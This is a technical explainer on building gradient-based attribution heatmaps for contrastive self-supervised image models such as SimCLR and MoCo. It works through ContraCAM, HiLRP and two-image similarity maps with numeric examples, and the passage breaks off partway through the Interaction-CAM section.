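# Gradient-based attribution maps for contrastive self-supervised models

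## Contrastive learning and attribution maps

Contrastive learning trains a neural network without labels to represent images. The network learns to produce similar vectors for altered copies of the same photograph and dissimilar vectors for copies of different photographs. Engineers then reuse the network for tasks such as classification or image search, often with far fewer labelled examples than they would otherwise need.

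An attribution map, or heatmap, gives each location in an image a number for its contribution to one chosen output of a model. Most attribution methods come from work on classifiers, where the obvious output to explain is a class score, such as the score for "cow". A contrastive model produces no class scores, so the user has to choose another number to explain, and the heatmap depends on that choice.

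### One image through contrastive training

Chen, Kornblith and colleagues proposed SimCLR in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020). The method makes two views of each photograph. For each view, it crops a random region, resizes it, distorts the colours and blurs the result. If the photograph shows a cow in a meadow, one view might contain the cow's head and some grass, and the other its flank and more grass. Each view is the other's positive, the item the model should place near it. Crops of one photograph tend to share a colour distribution, so without colour distortion a network could match them by colour and learn little else.

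Each view then passes through the encoder, in this case a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network that turns the image into 2,048 numbers. A small second network, the projection head, maps those numbers to an embedding $z$ of 128 numbers. SimCLR compares two embeddings by cosine similarity,

$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the directions of the two vectors.

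A network trained only to make the two cow views similar could do so perfectly by giving every image the same vector, a failure called collapse. SimCLR prevents this with negatives, which are images that the model should place far from the view being compared. A batch of $N$ photographs yields $2N$ views, and the negatives for each view are the $2(N-1)$ views of the other photographs. In a batch of 8,192 photographs, each view has 16,382 negatives.

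The InfoNCE loss combines these parts. For the two cow views $i$ and $j$ it is

$$\ell_{i,j}=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)},$$

where $k$ runs over every other view in the batch, the positive included, and $\tau$ is a constant, the temperature. The fraction is the probability of picking the positive out of the line-up. Its logarithm is the contrastive score, and the loss is that score with the sign reversed. The name InfoNCE comes from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), which presents the loss as the ordinary classification loss for identifying the positive correctly. Chen and colleagues use their own name for it, NT-Xent.

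A small example shows what the temperature does. Suppose the positive has similarity 0.9 and there are only two negatives, another cow at 0.5 and a bus at 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5 the positive gets a probability of 0.61 and the loss is 0.50. At 0.1 the probability rises to 0.98 and the loss drops to 0.02. The balance between the negatives shifts too: the other cow counts for about twice as much as the bus at the higher temperature, and for about 55 times as much at the lower one. The gradient of the contrastive score makes this explicit. Write $u$ for the normalised embedding of the view in question, $v_+$ and $v_-$ for those of the positive and the negatives, and $p$ for the probability that each receives. Then

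$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial u}=\frac{1}{\tau}\Big[(1-p_+)\,v_+-\sum_{-}p_-\,v_-\Big].$$

A gradient step moves the cow image's embedding toward the positive and away from each negative in proportion to that negative's probability, so the negatives that most resemble the cow have more influence than the others. Any heatmap built on this gradient weights the negatives the same way.

Böhm, Berens and Kobak (2022), in *Unsupervised visualization of image datasets using contrastive learning*, also calculate that with 1,024 photographs in a batch and a temperature of 0.5, the loss cannot fall below about 3.65, even if the positive has similarity 1 and every negative has similarity −1. The contrastive score in this setting is therefore never close to zero, which matters for one of the attribution methods below.

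After training, SimCLR's users throw away the projection head and keep the encoder. In tests on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, simple classifiers scored more than ten percentage points higher on the encoder's output than on the head's.

### Models with and without negatives

SimCLR draws its negatives from the current batch. *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019) introduced MoCo, which instead stores embeddings from earlier batches in a queue, so the number of negatives doesn't depend on batch size. A second encoder, whose weights slowly follow the first's, computes the stored embeddings. CLIP replaces the second view with a caption and uses the mismatched image–caption pairs within each batch as negatives. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million image–text pairs in *Learning Transferable Visual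 Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021).

The other four well-known methods use no negatives and avoid collapse by different means:

- BYOL, from *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* by Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), trains one network to predict the output of another, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the first's.
- SimSiam, from *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* by Chen and He (2020), does without the averaged network but blocks the gradient through one of its two branches. Without the block, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 67.7% to 0.1%, which is chance.
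- Barlow Twins, from the paper of that name by Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), correlates the coordinates of the two views' embeddings across a batch. Training pushes matching coordinates towards a correlation of 1 and all others towards 0.
- DINO, from *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* by Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), trains a student network to match a teacher's output distribution, and re-centres and sharpens the teacher's outputs to prevent collapse.

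Strictly speaking, only MoCo, SimCLR and CLIP are contrastive, since BYOL and DINO train without negatives. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), a review, classifies DINO as self-distillation. Heatmap studies often include the negative-free models too, but the difference affects what an analyst can explain. BYOL's training never involves a contrastive score, so anyone who wants one has to supply negatives that the training did not use. DINO's best-known pictures, in which bright regions trace the outlines of objects, show the network's attention weights, not the gradient of any output.

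### Attribution on an ordinary classifier

Let $S(x)$ be the target score, the single number whose gradient produces the map. For a classifier it might be the score for "cow". Let $x_i$ be one pixel value. The plain gradient map is

$$M_i=\left|\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\right|,$$

and its purpose is to find the pixels where a small change would move the score most. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced it for image classifiers, and it takes a single backward pass through the network. The maps tend to be speckled.

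Input×Gradient multiplies each slope by the pixel's own value,

$$M_i=x_i\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i},$$

to turn sensitivity into a rough estimate of contribution: how far the score would fall if the pixel went to zero and the network behaved like a straight line. Papers use the term "saliency map" for both formulas, so the label alone does not settle which one a figure shows.

SmoothGrad deals with the speckle. It adds random noise to the image $n$ times and averages the resulting maps,

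$$\hat M(x)=\frac1n\sum_{m=1}^{n}M(x+\epsilon_m),\qquad \epsilon_m\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I),$$

so that erratic local variation cancels and the stable part of the gradient remains. The original paper, *SmoothGrad* (2017), also combines it with two methods described next, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation.

Noise is not the only trouble with gradients. Imagine a score that climbs from 0 to 1 as a pixel brightens to half its range and then stays flat. At full brightness the gradient is zero, and both the plain gradient and Input×Gradient give the pixel no credit, although it produced the whole score. Integrated Gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), corrects for such saturation by adding up gradients along a straight path from a baseline image $x'$, often a black one, to the real image:

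$$M_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial S\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the example, the pixel now receives its full attribution of 1. More generally, the attributions sum to $S(x)-S(x')$, a property called completeness. Several sets of axioms single out this formula, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that each set fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The choice of baseline also visibly affects the map. With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets zero attribution, however the network uses it.

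Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass itself. Most image networks contain ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. If $a$ is the input to such a unit and $g$ the gradient that arrives from above, the method passes down

$$g'=\mathbb 1[a>0]\;\mathbb 1[g>0]\;g.$$

Discarding the negative gradients gives a cleaner picture of what raises the score $S$, but it hides what lowers it, and the result is generally no longer the gradient of $S$.

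Grad-CAM leaves the pixels and works on a late convolutional layer, whose channels $A^k$ each form a coarse grid of activations over the image. It averages the gradient over each channel's $H\times W$ positions to get one weight per channel, then sums the weighted channels and keeps the positive part:

$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad M_{ij}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_kA^k_{ij}\Big).$$

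It is meant to show which regions carry evidence for the score, using features that correspond more closely to objects than single pixels do (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). The map is blurry because a ResNet-50 with a 224-pixel input ends in a 7×7 grid, so each cell corresponds to a block 32 pixels wide. The formula above discards negative values after the sum, while *Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning* (Sammani, Joukovsky and Deligiannis, 2022) describes a version that drops channels with negative weights before it.

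### Choosing a target score

All of these formulas require an $S$. *How to Probe* (Gairola, Böhle et al., 2025) points out that training ties each output of a classifier to a class, but self-supervised training does not. An analyst can't simply use one of the embedding's 128 coordinates as $S$ either, because the InfoNCE loss gives no single coordinate a fixed meaning. Rotating all embeddings together leaves every cosine similarity, and therefore the loss, unchanged.

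Four quantities commonly replace the class score that a contrastive encoder lacks. The first is the contrastive score, which measures how well the image's positive stands out from a given set of negatives. *Object-aware Contrastive Learning for Debiased Scene Representation* (Mo, Kang and colleagues, 2021) uses it to build ContraCAM heatmaps. The second is the similarity between two images, which Sammani and colleagues use to produce a map for each image. The third is the dot product of an embedding with itself, $z\cdot z$. It needs no second image, but it must be computed before normalisation because every normalised vector has length one. The fourth, used by Gairola and colleagues, is the class score of a probe, a small classifier that the analyst trains with labels on top of the frozen encoder.

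CLIP is more like an ordinary classifier than the other contrastive models are. The similarity between an image and a sentence such as "a photo of a cow" can serve as a class score, and Radford and colleagues classify images this way.

Different substitute targets can give different attribution maps for the same photograph of a cow in a meadow. If the target is the contrastive score and the negatives are city streets, both the grass and the cow help distinguish the photograph from the negatives. If the negatives show other meadows, the grass loses most of its contribution because it also raises the similarity to them. If the target is similarity to a photograph of an empty meadow, the grass may account for nearly all of the score. A probe that separates cows from horses would rely on other features. These maps would differ, but each could be correct for its own target.

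Integrated Gradients needs a baseline, which *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) defines as an uninformative input that the model scores near zero. No image meets that condition for a contrastive score that cannot exceed −3.65. With a black image as the baseline, completeness still holds, but the map then explains the difference in score between the cow and the black image, which has an embedding like any other image.

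### Three questions about one heatmap

Where the cow is in the photograph, what this particular score responded to, and what the model relies on in general are three separate questions. We confuse them if we conclude from a heatmap that highlights the cow that the model has found the cow and relies on it.

A person can answer the first question by drawing a box, without a model. A map's plausibility is how well it agrees with that box, or with what a viewer expects to see. Its faithfulness is how well it reflects what the model used, which is the subject of the second question. If the score came from the grass, a map that highlights the cow is plausible but misleading, while a faithful map highlights the grass and looks like a mistake. Praise for attribution methods often concerns plausibility alone. For example, the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes SmoothGrad's maps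 as more aligned with human expectations than plain gradients. That is a reason to find the maps readable, but it is not evidence that the network used the highlighted pixels.

Even a perfectly faithful map does not answer the third question, because it covers only one image and one target score and, for a contrastive score, one set of negatives. A claim that the model relies on backgrounds, for example, has to hold across many images, and changing the backgrounds tests it far more directly than looking at more maps.

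Contrastive models have a further gap, because the contrastive score passes through the projection head that users later discard. Chen and colleagues trained a version of SimCLR with rotated images, then tried to predict which of four rotations had been applied. Accuracy was 67.6% using the encoder's output and 25.6% using the head's, where guessing would give 25%. The head had removed information that the encoder's output still contained. A region that matters only through information the head removes will look unimportant in a map of the contrastive score, but may still affect a classifier built on the encoder.

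## From the contrastive loss to a heatmap

ContraCAM, which Mo and colleagues introduced in 2021, applies Grad-CAM to the contrastive score. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed Grad-CAM for classifiers but allow any differentiable output as the target, such as a word in a generated caption, so the method needs little adjustment. Interpreting the resulting heatmap is harder, because the contrastive score compares an image with other images and ignores the length of the image's embedding.

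### How ContraCAM builds its map

The procedure starts with a trained network, usually a ResNet trained with MoCo v2. Suppose the image to explain shows a giraffe on a savannah and is in a batch with 63 other photographs picked at random.

1. The encoder processes the whole batch. ContraCAM stores the activations $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer, before the network pools them into a single vector, and then runs the pooled vector through the projection head to get each image's embedding.
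2. ContraCAM computes the contrastive score $s$ of the giraffe photograph. The photograph serves as its own positive, and the other 63 serve as negatives.
3. It takes the gradient of $s$ with respect to every activation and averages it over each channel, which gives one weight per channel.
4. It sets all negative channel weights to zero.
5. It multiplies each channel by its weight, adds the channels up, applies a ReLU, enlarges the result to the size of the image and rescales it to run from 0 to 1.

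In the notation of the previous section, ContraCAM replaces each Grad-CAM weight $\alpha_k$ with $\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha_k)$ and rescales the resulting map $M$ to

$$\hat M_{ij}=\frac{M_{ij}-\min M}{\max M-\min M}.$$

The method differs from ordinary Grad-CAM only in the contrastive target and the clipping in step 4. A ResNet's last activations come out of a ReLU and are never negative, so once the weights are also non-negative, the second ReLU has no effect.

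The score in step 2 depends on 64 embeddings, but the code differentiates through only one of them and treats the rest as constants. This matters because the code sums the scores of all 64 photographs and takes a single gradient of the total. The giraffe photograph is a negative for each of the other 63, so if its embedding weren't held constant in their scores, its map would also include its effect on those scores.

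A single pass often finds only part of an object, or one object of several, so ContraCAM repeats the procedure. It fades out the regions it has already found by multiplying each pixel by one minus its map value, then computes a new map from the masked image. The final map keeps the highest value from any pass for each pixel. In later passes, the masked image is the one being explained, and the original photograph is its positive. The negatives include masked versions of the other photographs, in which any similar objects have also faded. Mo and colleagues use ten passes in their localisation tests and find that the overlap with annotated objects changes little after the fifth. They also enlarge the activation grid from 7×7 to 14×14 by reducing the stride of a late layer, so that the map can pick out smaller objects.

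### The gradient of the contrastive score

To see what such a map responds to, let $z$ be the image's embedding before normalisation and $u=z/\lVert z\rVert$ its unit vector. Let $p$ now stand for the unit vector of the positive and $n_k$ for those of the negatives. Write $\pi_+$ for the softmax probability of the positive, which is the fraction inside the logarithm of the contrastive score, and $\pi_k$ for that of each negative. The previous section gave the gradient of the score with respect to $u$, with $p$ and the $n_k$ held fixed. The network produces $z$, however, and normalisation stands between $z$ and $u$. If $z$ moves along its own direction, only its length changes and $u$ stays where it is. If $z$ moves sideways, $u$ turns, and it turns less the longer $z$ is. The derivative of $u$ with respect to $z$ expresses both facts:

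$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial z}=\frac{1}{\lVert z\rVert}\big(I-uu^\top\big).$$

The matrix $I-uu^\top$ removes from any vector the part that points along $u$. The chain rule combines this with the earlier gradient:

$$\nabla_z s=\frac{1}{\tau\lVert z\rVert}\big(I-uu^\top\big)\Big[(1-\pi_+)\,p-\sum_k\pi_k n_k\Big].$$

In *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025) derive the same result for a temperature of 1. They also show that the gradient of the cosine similarity between an image and its positive has length $\sin\phi/\lVert z\rVert$, where $\phi$ is the angle between the two embeddings. The pull of the positive therefore weakens as the embeddings line up and disappears at an angle of zero.

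ContraCAM's first pass is exactly that case. When the photograph is its own positive, $p=u$, and $(I-uu^\top)u=0$. Because the probabilities add up to one, the rest of the gradient becomes

$$\nabla_z s=-\frac{1-\pi_+}{\tau\lVert z\rVert}\big(I-uu^\top\big)\sum_k q_k n_k,\qquad q_k=\frac{\pi_k}{1-\pi_+},$$

where the $q_k$ are softmax weights among the negatives alone. Only the negatives determine the direction of this gradient. The map therefore shows what sets the photograph apart from the other images in the batch, and nothing about what the network would recognise again in a second view of the giraffe.

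Mo and colleagues remark in a footnote that using the image as its own positive does not affect the score. Strictly speaking, it does, since $\pi_+$ enters the common factor in front, but that factor multiplies every location equally and the rescaling in step 5 removes it. Their general formula also allows the positive to come from MoCo's slow-moving second encoder, which would make $p$ close to $u$ but not equal to it. Their pseudo-code uses the same network for both, so $p$ equals $u$ and the cancellation is exact.

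The same algebra explains why ContraCAM needs negatives even for a model such as BYOL, which was trained without them. With no negatives, the target would be the similarity of the embedding to itself. That is 1 for every image, so its gradient would be zero and could not produce a heatmap.

From the second pass on, the image and its positive differ, so the positive term returns. If the embedding is just the pooled activations, this term favours features that the mask has weakened relative to the original photograph. Mo and colleagues use the original as the positive to bring out objects that earlier passes missed. In this simplified setting, only the negatives and the fading of what earlier passes found help to reveal those objects, though a real network with overlapping channels and a projection head may behave differently.

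### An example with two locations

This example uses a tiny network whose last layer has two locations and two channels, one that responds to animals and one to savannah. The left half of the photograph shows the animal and has activations (4, 0). The right half shows the savannah and has activations (0, 4). Average pooling gives the embedding $z=(2,2)$, and there is no projection head. The photograph is its own positive, and the temperature is 0.5.

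We now add a single negative, a picture of an animal without savannah, with embedding (1, 0). Its similarity to the photograph is 0.71, and the softmax gives it a probability of 0.36. Removing the part of (1, 0) that points along $u$ leaves (0.5, −0.5). The gradient points in the opposite direction, so it lowers the animal channel and raises the savannah channel. The channel weights are −0.063 and 0.063, which gives −0.25 on the left and 0.25 on the right. After clipping and rescaling, the animal gets 0 and the savannah gets 1.

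A negative with embedding (0, 1), an empty savannah, reverses everything:

| Negatives | Animal, before clipping | Savannah, before clipping | Final map |
|---|---|---|---|
| One animal picture | −0.25 | 0.25 | Savannah bright, animal dark |
| One savannah picture | 0.25 | −0.25 | Animal bright, savannah dark |
| One of each | 0 | 0 | None (division of zero by zero) |

The photograph and the network are the same in all three rows. In the third row, the sum of the two negatives points in the same direction as the photograph's embedding. Any small turn of that embedding moves it toward one negative and away from the other by the same amount, so the gradient is zero.

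A third location shows the effect of clipping the channel weights before the sum. Suppose the giraffe's legs stand in tall grass and that patch has activations (2, 2). The pooled embedding is still (2, 2). With the animal picture as the negative, ordinary Grad-CAM adds a negative contribution from the animal channel to an equal positive one from the savannah channel, and the patch gets 0. ContraCAM first sets the animal channel's negative weight to zero, so the patch gets half the brightness of the open savannah. Mo and colleagues clip the weights because similar objects in the batch produce negative signals that cancel positive ones. In their tests, maps without clipping overlapped less with annotated objects. However, a clipped map no longer shows the net effect of a region, so the grassy patch appears to raise the score even though its two contributions cancel.

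This kind of clipping requires channels. Mo and colleagues also propagated the gradient of the same score back to the pixels, using Integrated Gradients from a black image and SmoothGrad, and averaging ten gradients for each. Both methods produced scattered points that covered larger regions than ContraCAM did. Mo and colleagues suspect that negative signals caused this, and they could not easily remove those signals from a pixel map.

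### How much the negatives matter

Mo and colleagues ran a version of the animal example on a real network. They computed ContraCAM twice for a photograph of a giraffe. The map highlighted the giraffe when the negatives were a random batch, and the background when the negatives were all giraffes. They show this for only one photograph, as a sanity check, but the gradient formula predicts the same switch whenever the negatives share the object and differ in the setting.

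ContraCAM can find objects only when the batch is suitable. Mo and colleagues state their assumption that the images have similar backgrounds but different objects. A user who wants to know what a network relies on can't assume this holds, because a giraffe that appears bright in the heatmap may reflect the choice of negatives as much as the network.

Mo and colleagues' results on CUB, a collection of bird photographs, fit this account less well. The maps usually mark the birds, although one might expect them to avoid birds if the negatives come from the same collection and so also show birds. This is probably because species differ in plumage and shape, while leaves and branches recur across photographs. Even so, Mo and colleagues report that the maps also mark branches.

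The number of negatives seems to matter less than their content. With batches of 4 random images instead of 64, the average overlap with human-drawn masks, where 1 is a perfect match, fell from 0.460 to 0.451 on CUB and from 0.776 to 0.731 on a collection of flowers. It did not fall on a subset of ImageNet. Mo and colleagues conclude that a few random images are enough and that unlucky batches are rare. However, averages over a dataset can hide large changes in single maps, and the temperature affects how rare an unlucky batch is. For example, if 62 of 63 negatives are unrelated to the giraffe photograph, with similarity 0, and one shows another giraffe, with similarity 0.7, the other giraffe gets 35% of the total weight on the negatives at a temperature of 0.2. At 0.1 it gets 95%, so the random batch behaves almost like a batch of giraffes.

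Bouayed, Deslauriers-Gauthier and colleagues (2024), in *CNN Explainability with Multivector Tucker Saliency Maps for Self-Supervised Models*, reject contrastive Grad-CAM on similar grounds. They object that the contrastive loss depends heavily on the batch size and on the transformations that produce the views, and that its gradient is unstable. The objection about transformations applies to maps that use a second crop as the positive, but not to ContraCAM's first pass, which compares the photograph with itself. The objection about batch size holds, although the results above suggest that the batch's composition is the larger problem.

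Their own method avoids the issue by having no target score. It decomposes the block of activations to find the mixture of channels that accounts for the most variation, then uses that mixture as the channel weights. The resulting map does not depend on any other images. However, it shows where the activations are strong and varied, and a projection head might ignore those activations. A map without a target cannot explain why the model placed two photographs close together or far apart. For that purpose, it is more useful to keep the contrastive score and publish the negatives along with the heatmap.

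### Why unclipped maps sum to zero

In every row of the table above, the two values before clipping add up to zero. The numbers were not chosen to make this happen. It follows from cosine similarity, which ignores length: for any positive number $c$, the embeddings $z$ and $cz$ have the same unit vector and hence the same score. Stretching $z$ a little leaves $s$ unchanged, which means that

$$z\cdot\nabla_z s=0.$$

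Now let the embedding be the average of the activations over the $H\times W$ grid, so that each $z_k$ is the mean of channel $A^k$. Every location in a channel then has the same gradient, $\frac{1}{HW}\,\partial s/\partial z_k$, and this is also the channel's Grad-CAM weight. The sum of the unclipped map over the image is

$$\sum_{i,j}\sum_k\frac{1}{HW}\frac{\partial s}{\partial z_k}A^k_{ij}=\sum_k\frac{\partial s}{\partial z_k}z_k=z\cdot\nabla_z s=0.$$

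The map's positive and negative values sum to zero for every photograph, so the map can't show what share of the evidence each region supplied. A user might hope to read a class-score map that way, taking a region with a quarter of the total to have supplied a quarter of the evidence. The contrastive map can still show which regions turn the embedding away from the negative examples and which turn it toward them.

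A projection head may break the balance. Let $h$ be the pooled activations that enter the head. By the same steps, the map now sums to $h\cdot\nabla_h s$, the rate at which the score changes as $h$ is scaled. If the head consists only of linear layers without bias terms and ReLUs, doubling $h$ doubles the embedding without changing its direction, and the sum remains zero. With a bias term, the direction can change. For example, a head that adds the fixed vector (1, 0) to its input turns (2, 2) into (3, 2) and (4, 4) into (5, 4), which points in another direction, so the score depends on the length of $h$.

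Batch normalisation with stored statistics has the same effect, because it subtracts a fixed mean. *Learning Common Rationale to Improve Self-Supervised Representation for Fine-Grained Visual Recognition Problems* (Shu, van den Hengel and Liu, 2023) describes a MoCo v2 head that ends in a batch-normalised layer, and maps computed through such a head will generally not sum to zero. ContraCAM passes its gradient through the head, so even its unclipped maps may have a non-zero total. That total depends on the head's fixed offsets and does not measure the strength of the evidence.

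Cosine similarity ignores an embedding's length, but that length carries information. Draganov and colleagues trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, then gave it images from CIFAR-100, which has different classes. The unfamiliar images received clearly shorter embeddings. The researchers interpret length as a sign of the network's confidence. A map of a cosine similarity or of the contrastive score cannot show which part of an image made its embedding long or short, because changing the embedding's length changes neither target.

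### How HiLRP avoids the zero sum

A total of zero is a serious problem for attribution methods whose values are meant to add up to the target score. The best-known example is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the score at the output and divides it among the units of each layer in turn, keeping the total the same. Each unit's share is called its relevance.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, studied what happens to relevance in transformers when Input×Gradient does the dividing. They found that it collapses at LayerNorm, a layer that subtracts the mean of its inputs and divides by their spread. If $V$ is the variance of the inputs and $\epsilon$ a small constant that prevents division by zero, the total below the layer equals the total above it multiplied by

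$$1-\frac{V}{\epsilon+V}.$$

With a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.00001, the normalization layer preserves one part in a hundred thousand of the total attribution. One remedy is to detach the divisor, which means the software computes it as usual but treats it as a constant when taking the gradient. The layer then behaves like a linear one and preserves the total.

Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, carry this remedy over to self-supervised models. HiLRP is a form of LRP for vision transformers, including those that shrink the image grid in stages. Its label-free target is the cosine similarity between an image $x$ and its mirror image $x'$,

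$$s=\frac{g(x)\cdot g(x')}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(x')\rVert},$$

where $g$ is the frozen encoder. The map is meant to show what in $x$ supports the encoder's indifference to mirroring. As the target ignores length, its relevance would sum to zero, so Nishankar and colleagues detach the denominator. Calling its value $C$, the relevance of the $k$-th coordinate of the embedding is $g_k(x)\,g_k(x')/C$, and these values add up to exactly $s$.

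In the giraffe example, suppose the mirrored photograph has the same embedding as the original, (2, 2). The similarity is 1 and its ordinary gradient is zero, so an ordinary Grad-CAM map would be blank. Detaching the denominator gives 0.5 to the animal and 0.5 to the savannah, which is a sensible measure of how much each half contributes to the similarity.

The detached gradient is a poor guide to what would happen if the image changed. A stronger response to the animal would turn the embedding away from (2, 2) and lower the similarity, but the detached gradient implies that it would raise it. A figure caption should state whether the map divides up the existing similarity, as a detached map does, or shows how small changes would affect it, as the true gradient does.

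Detaching the norm would also work for the contrastive score, and it would restore the self-positive that vanished from ContraCAM. With the animal picture as the negative, the unclipped values would change from −0.25 to −0.15 for the animal and from 0.25 to 0.36 for the savannah. They would no longer sum to zero, but the savannah would still have the higher value because the map would still depend on the negatives.

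HiLRP's values add up to the score more closely inside the network than at the pixels. In tests on class scores with five transformers, the pixel values summed to between 0.13 and 0.77 of the score. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the gap to a rule for the first layers that makes the maps less noisy. Because of this gap, each pixel value is at best an approximate share of the score.

### What rescaling hides

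ContraCAM's last step rescales every map to fill the range from 0 to 1, so a map with values between 0 and 0.000001 looks the same as one with values between 0 and 10. The brightest pixel is always fully bright, even when the score barely responded to anything.

If the photograph is its own positive and all 63 negatives have similarity 0, the positive gets a probability of about 0.10 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.997 at 0.1. At 0.1 the score is almost at its maximum, so no change can raise it much. The gradient is more than sixty times smaller than at 0.5, but the two heatmaps are identical after rescaling.

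Near-cancellation is more troublesome because it makes the heatmap arbitrary. In the earlier example, using one animal picture and one savannah picture as negatives gave no map at all. If one of the two is very slightly closer to the photograph, a tiny gradient remains, and rescaling makes one half of the photograph fully bright and the other fully dark. Swapping which negative is closer would swap the halves, and either heatmap would look like a strong result to a viewer.

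Tests that check only the brightest region do not catch this because, as Nishankar and colleagues note, a map that sums to zero still has a maximum. They applied an older version of LRP, which had no rules for some of the layers, to class scores from transformers. The relevance summed to zero on four of the five networks. On one of those four, EfficientViT-B2, the brightest pixel still fell on the annotated object in 93% of images, compared with 97% for HiLRP.

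For cosine-based targets, a map should not be rejected just because its values sum to zero, since that sum follows correctly from the target. The size of the values before rescaling is more informative. Printing the raw maximum beside each heatmap would let readers tell a strong response from a faint one. Readers could also use raw values to compare images when the network, target and temperature are the same, which they cannot do with the rescaled brightness.

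### The score and the loss give different maps

The contrastive loss is the contrastive score with its sign reversed, and many descriptions use the two terms interchangeably. Confusing them is harmless in training, because lowering the loss raises the score, but it changes the heatmap. The gradient of the loss points in the opposite direction to the gradient of the score, so every channel weight changes sign, and clipping then keeps the channels it would otherwise have removed.

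With the animal picture as the negative, the score had channel weights of −0.063 for the animal and 0.063 for the savannah, and its map highlighted the savannah. The loss reverses these signs, so its map highlights the animal. Using the loss in place of the score is an easy error to miss because the wrong map looks better, even though the animal is the part that makes the photograph harder to tell apart from the negative.

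With many channels, the clipped map of the loss isn't the clipped map of the score with its colours inverted. Each map keeps a different set of channels, so a region where both sets are active can be bright in both maps. After clipping, neither map can be computed from the other. Selvaraju and colleagues sometimes reverse the gradient of a class score on purpose, to find regions whose removal would make the network more confident in that class. They label the results counterfactual explanations, so readers know which way to interpret them.

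Published formulas do not always make the sign clear. Shu and colleagues print their map as the ReLU of the loss gradient times the activations, and they define the contrastive loss with its usual minus sign. Taken literally, this formula keeps the regions that raise the loss, although the text describes the map as each region's contribution to telling images apart. A footnote may explain the mismatch, since it gives a classifier's cross-entropy loss as the logarithm of the correct class's probability, without the minus sign, which makes it a score. Their heatmaps may well have the intended sign, but a reader who implements the printed formula will get the opposite one.

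*On Learning Discriminative Features from Synthesized Data for Self-Supervised Fine-Grained Visual Recognition* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same formula in training. The method computes one Grad-CAM value for each coordinate of the encoder's output and adds noise to the coordinates with low values, so that the network learns to disregard them. The text describes high values as marking features that help to minimise the loss, but under the printed formula those features get a value of zero and receive the most noise. The method improved accuracy on bird species from 63.98% to 66.17%, but this result does not establish which sign the code used, because the placement of the noise also depends on how much each coordinate varies across the dataset.

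Anyone with access to the network can determine the sign by slightly increasing the activations in a highlighted channel and recomputing the score. In the two-location example with the animal picture as the negative, raising the savannah activation from 4 to 5 increases the score from −0.44 to −0.39, which confirms that the map with the bright savannah is the one for the score.

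## Heatmaps for the similarity of two images

The contrastive score of the giraffe photograph depended on 63 other images. Its similarity to a single other photograph is a simpler target and often a more useful one, for example when an image search returns an unexpected match. Most methods for this target produce one heatmap for each image. Two separate heatmaps cannot show which part of one photograph matched which part of the other, so other methods give a number to every pair of regions, one from each image.

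### One heatmap for each image

The simplest approach takes the gradient of the similarity $s$ with respect to the activations of both images and builds a Grad-CAM map from each. Sammani and colleagues use a version that weights every activation by its own gradient, if that gradient is positive:

$$E_1=\sum_k\Big[\frac{\partial s}{\partial A_1^k}\Big]_+\odot A_1^k,\qquad E_2=\sum_k\Big[\frac{\partial s}{\partial A_2^k}\Big]_+\odot A_2^k.$$

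Here $\odot$ multiplies location by location and $[\cdot]_+$ sets negative values to zero. They treat this as a baseline and object that it misses the interaction between the two images because it explains each one independently.

When a heatmap explains the similarity of two images, the heatmap for one image depends on the other. Suppose the embeddings $z$ and $z'$ are the two images' activations averaged over all locations, and the target is their dot product. The gradient for a channel of the first image is then proportional to the average of that channel in the second. The first heatmap therefore compares each location of the first image with the whole of the second. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) shows this dependence in maps of the distance between two embeddings. For a picture of a dog and a car, the map highlights the car when the reference image shows a car,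 and the dog when it shows a dog.

What the two heatmaps leave out is the pairing of regions. Take the giraffe photograph from the previous section, with activations (4, 0) in the animal half and (0, 4) in the savannah half, and compare it with three other photographs. All three have the pooled embedding (2, 2), so the dot product is 8 each time. It splits into four contributions, one for each pair of halves:

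| Second photograph | Animal with left half | Animal with right half | Savannah with left half | Savannah with right half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal left, savannah right | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Savannah left, animal right | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Both mixed evenly in each half | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the first photograph's heatmap, the value for each half, animal or savannah, is the sum of that half's contributions. Both values are 4 in every row. The same is true of the second photograph's heatmap, so the three comparisons have identical heatmaps even though they work in different ways.

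### Interaction-CAM

Sammani and colleagues propose Interaction-CAM to bring the relation between the images into the channel weights. It adds two terms to the baseline.

The joint activation term $c_k$ measures whether both images activate channel $k$. The method reduces the channel to one number per image by averaging, taking the maximum or applying a self-attention step, then multiplies the two numbers. A channel that is strong in one image and weak in the other gets a low value.

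The gradient interaction matrix compares the gradients of every channel $k$ in the first image with those of every channel $l$ in the second:

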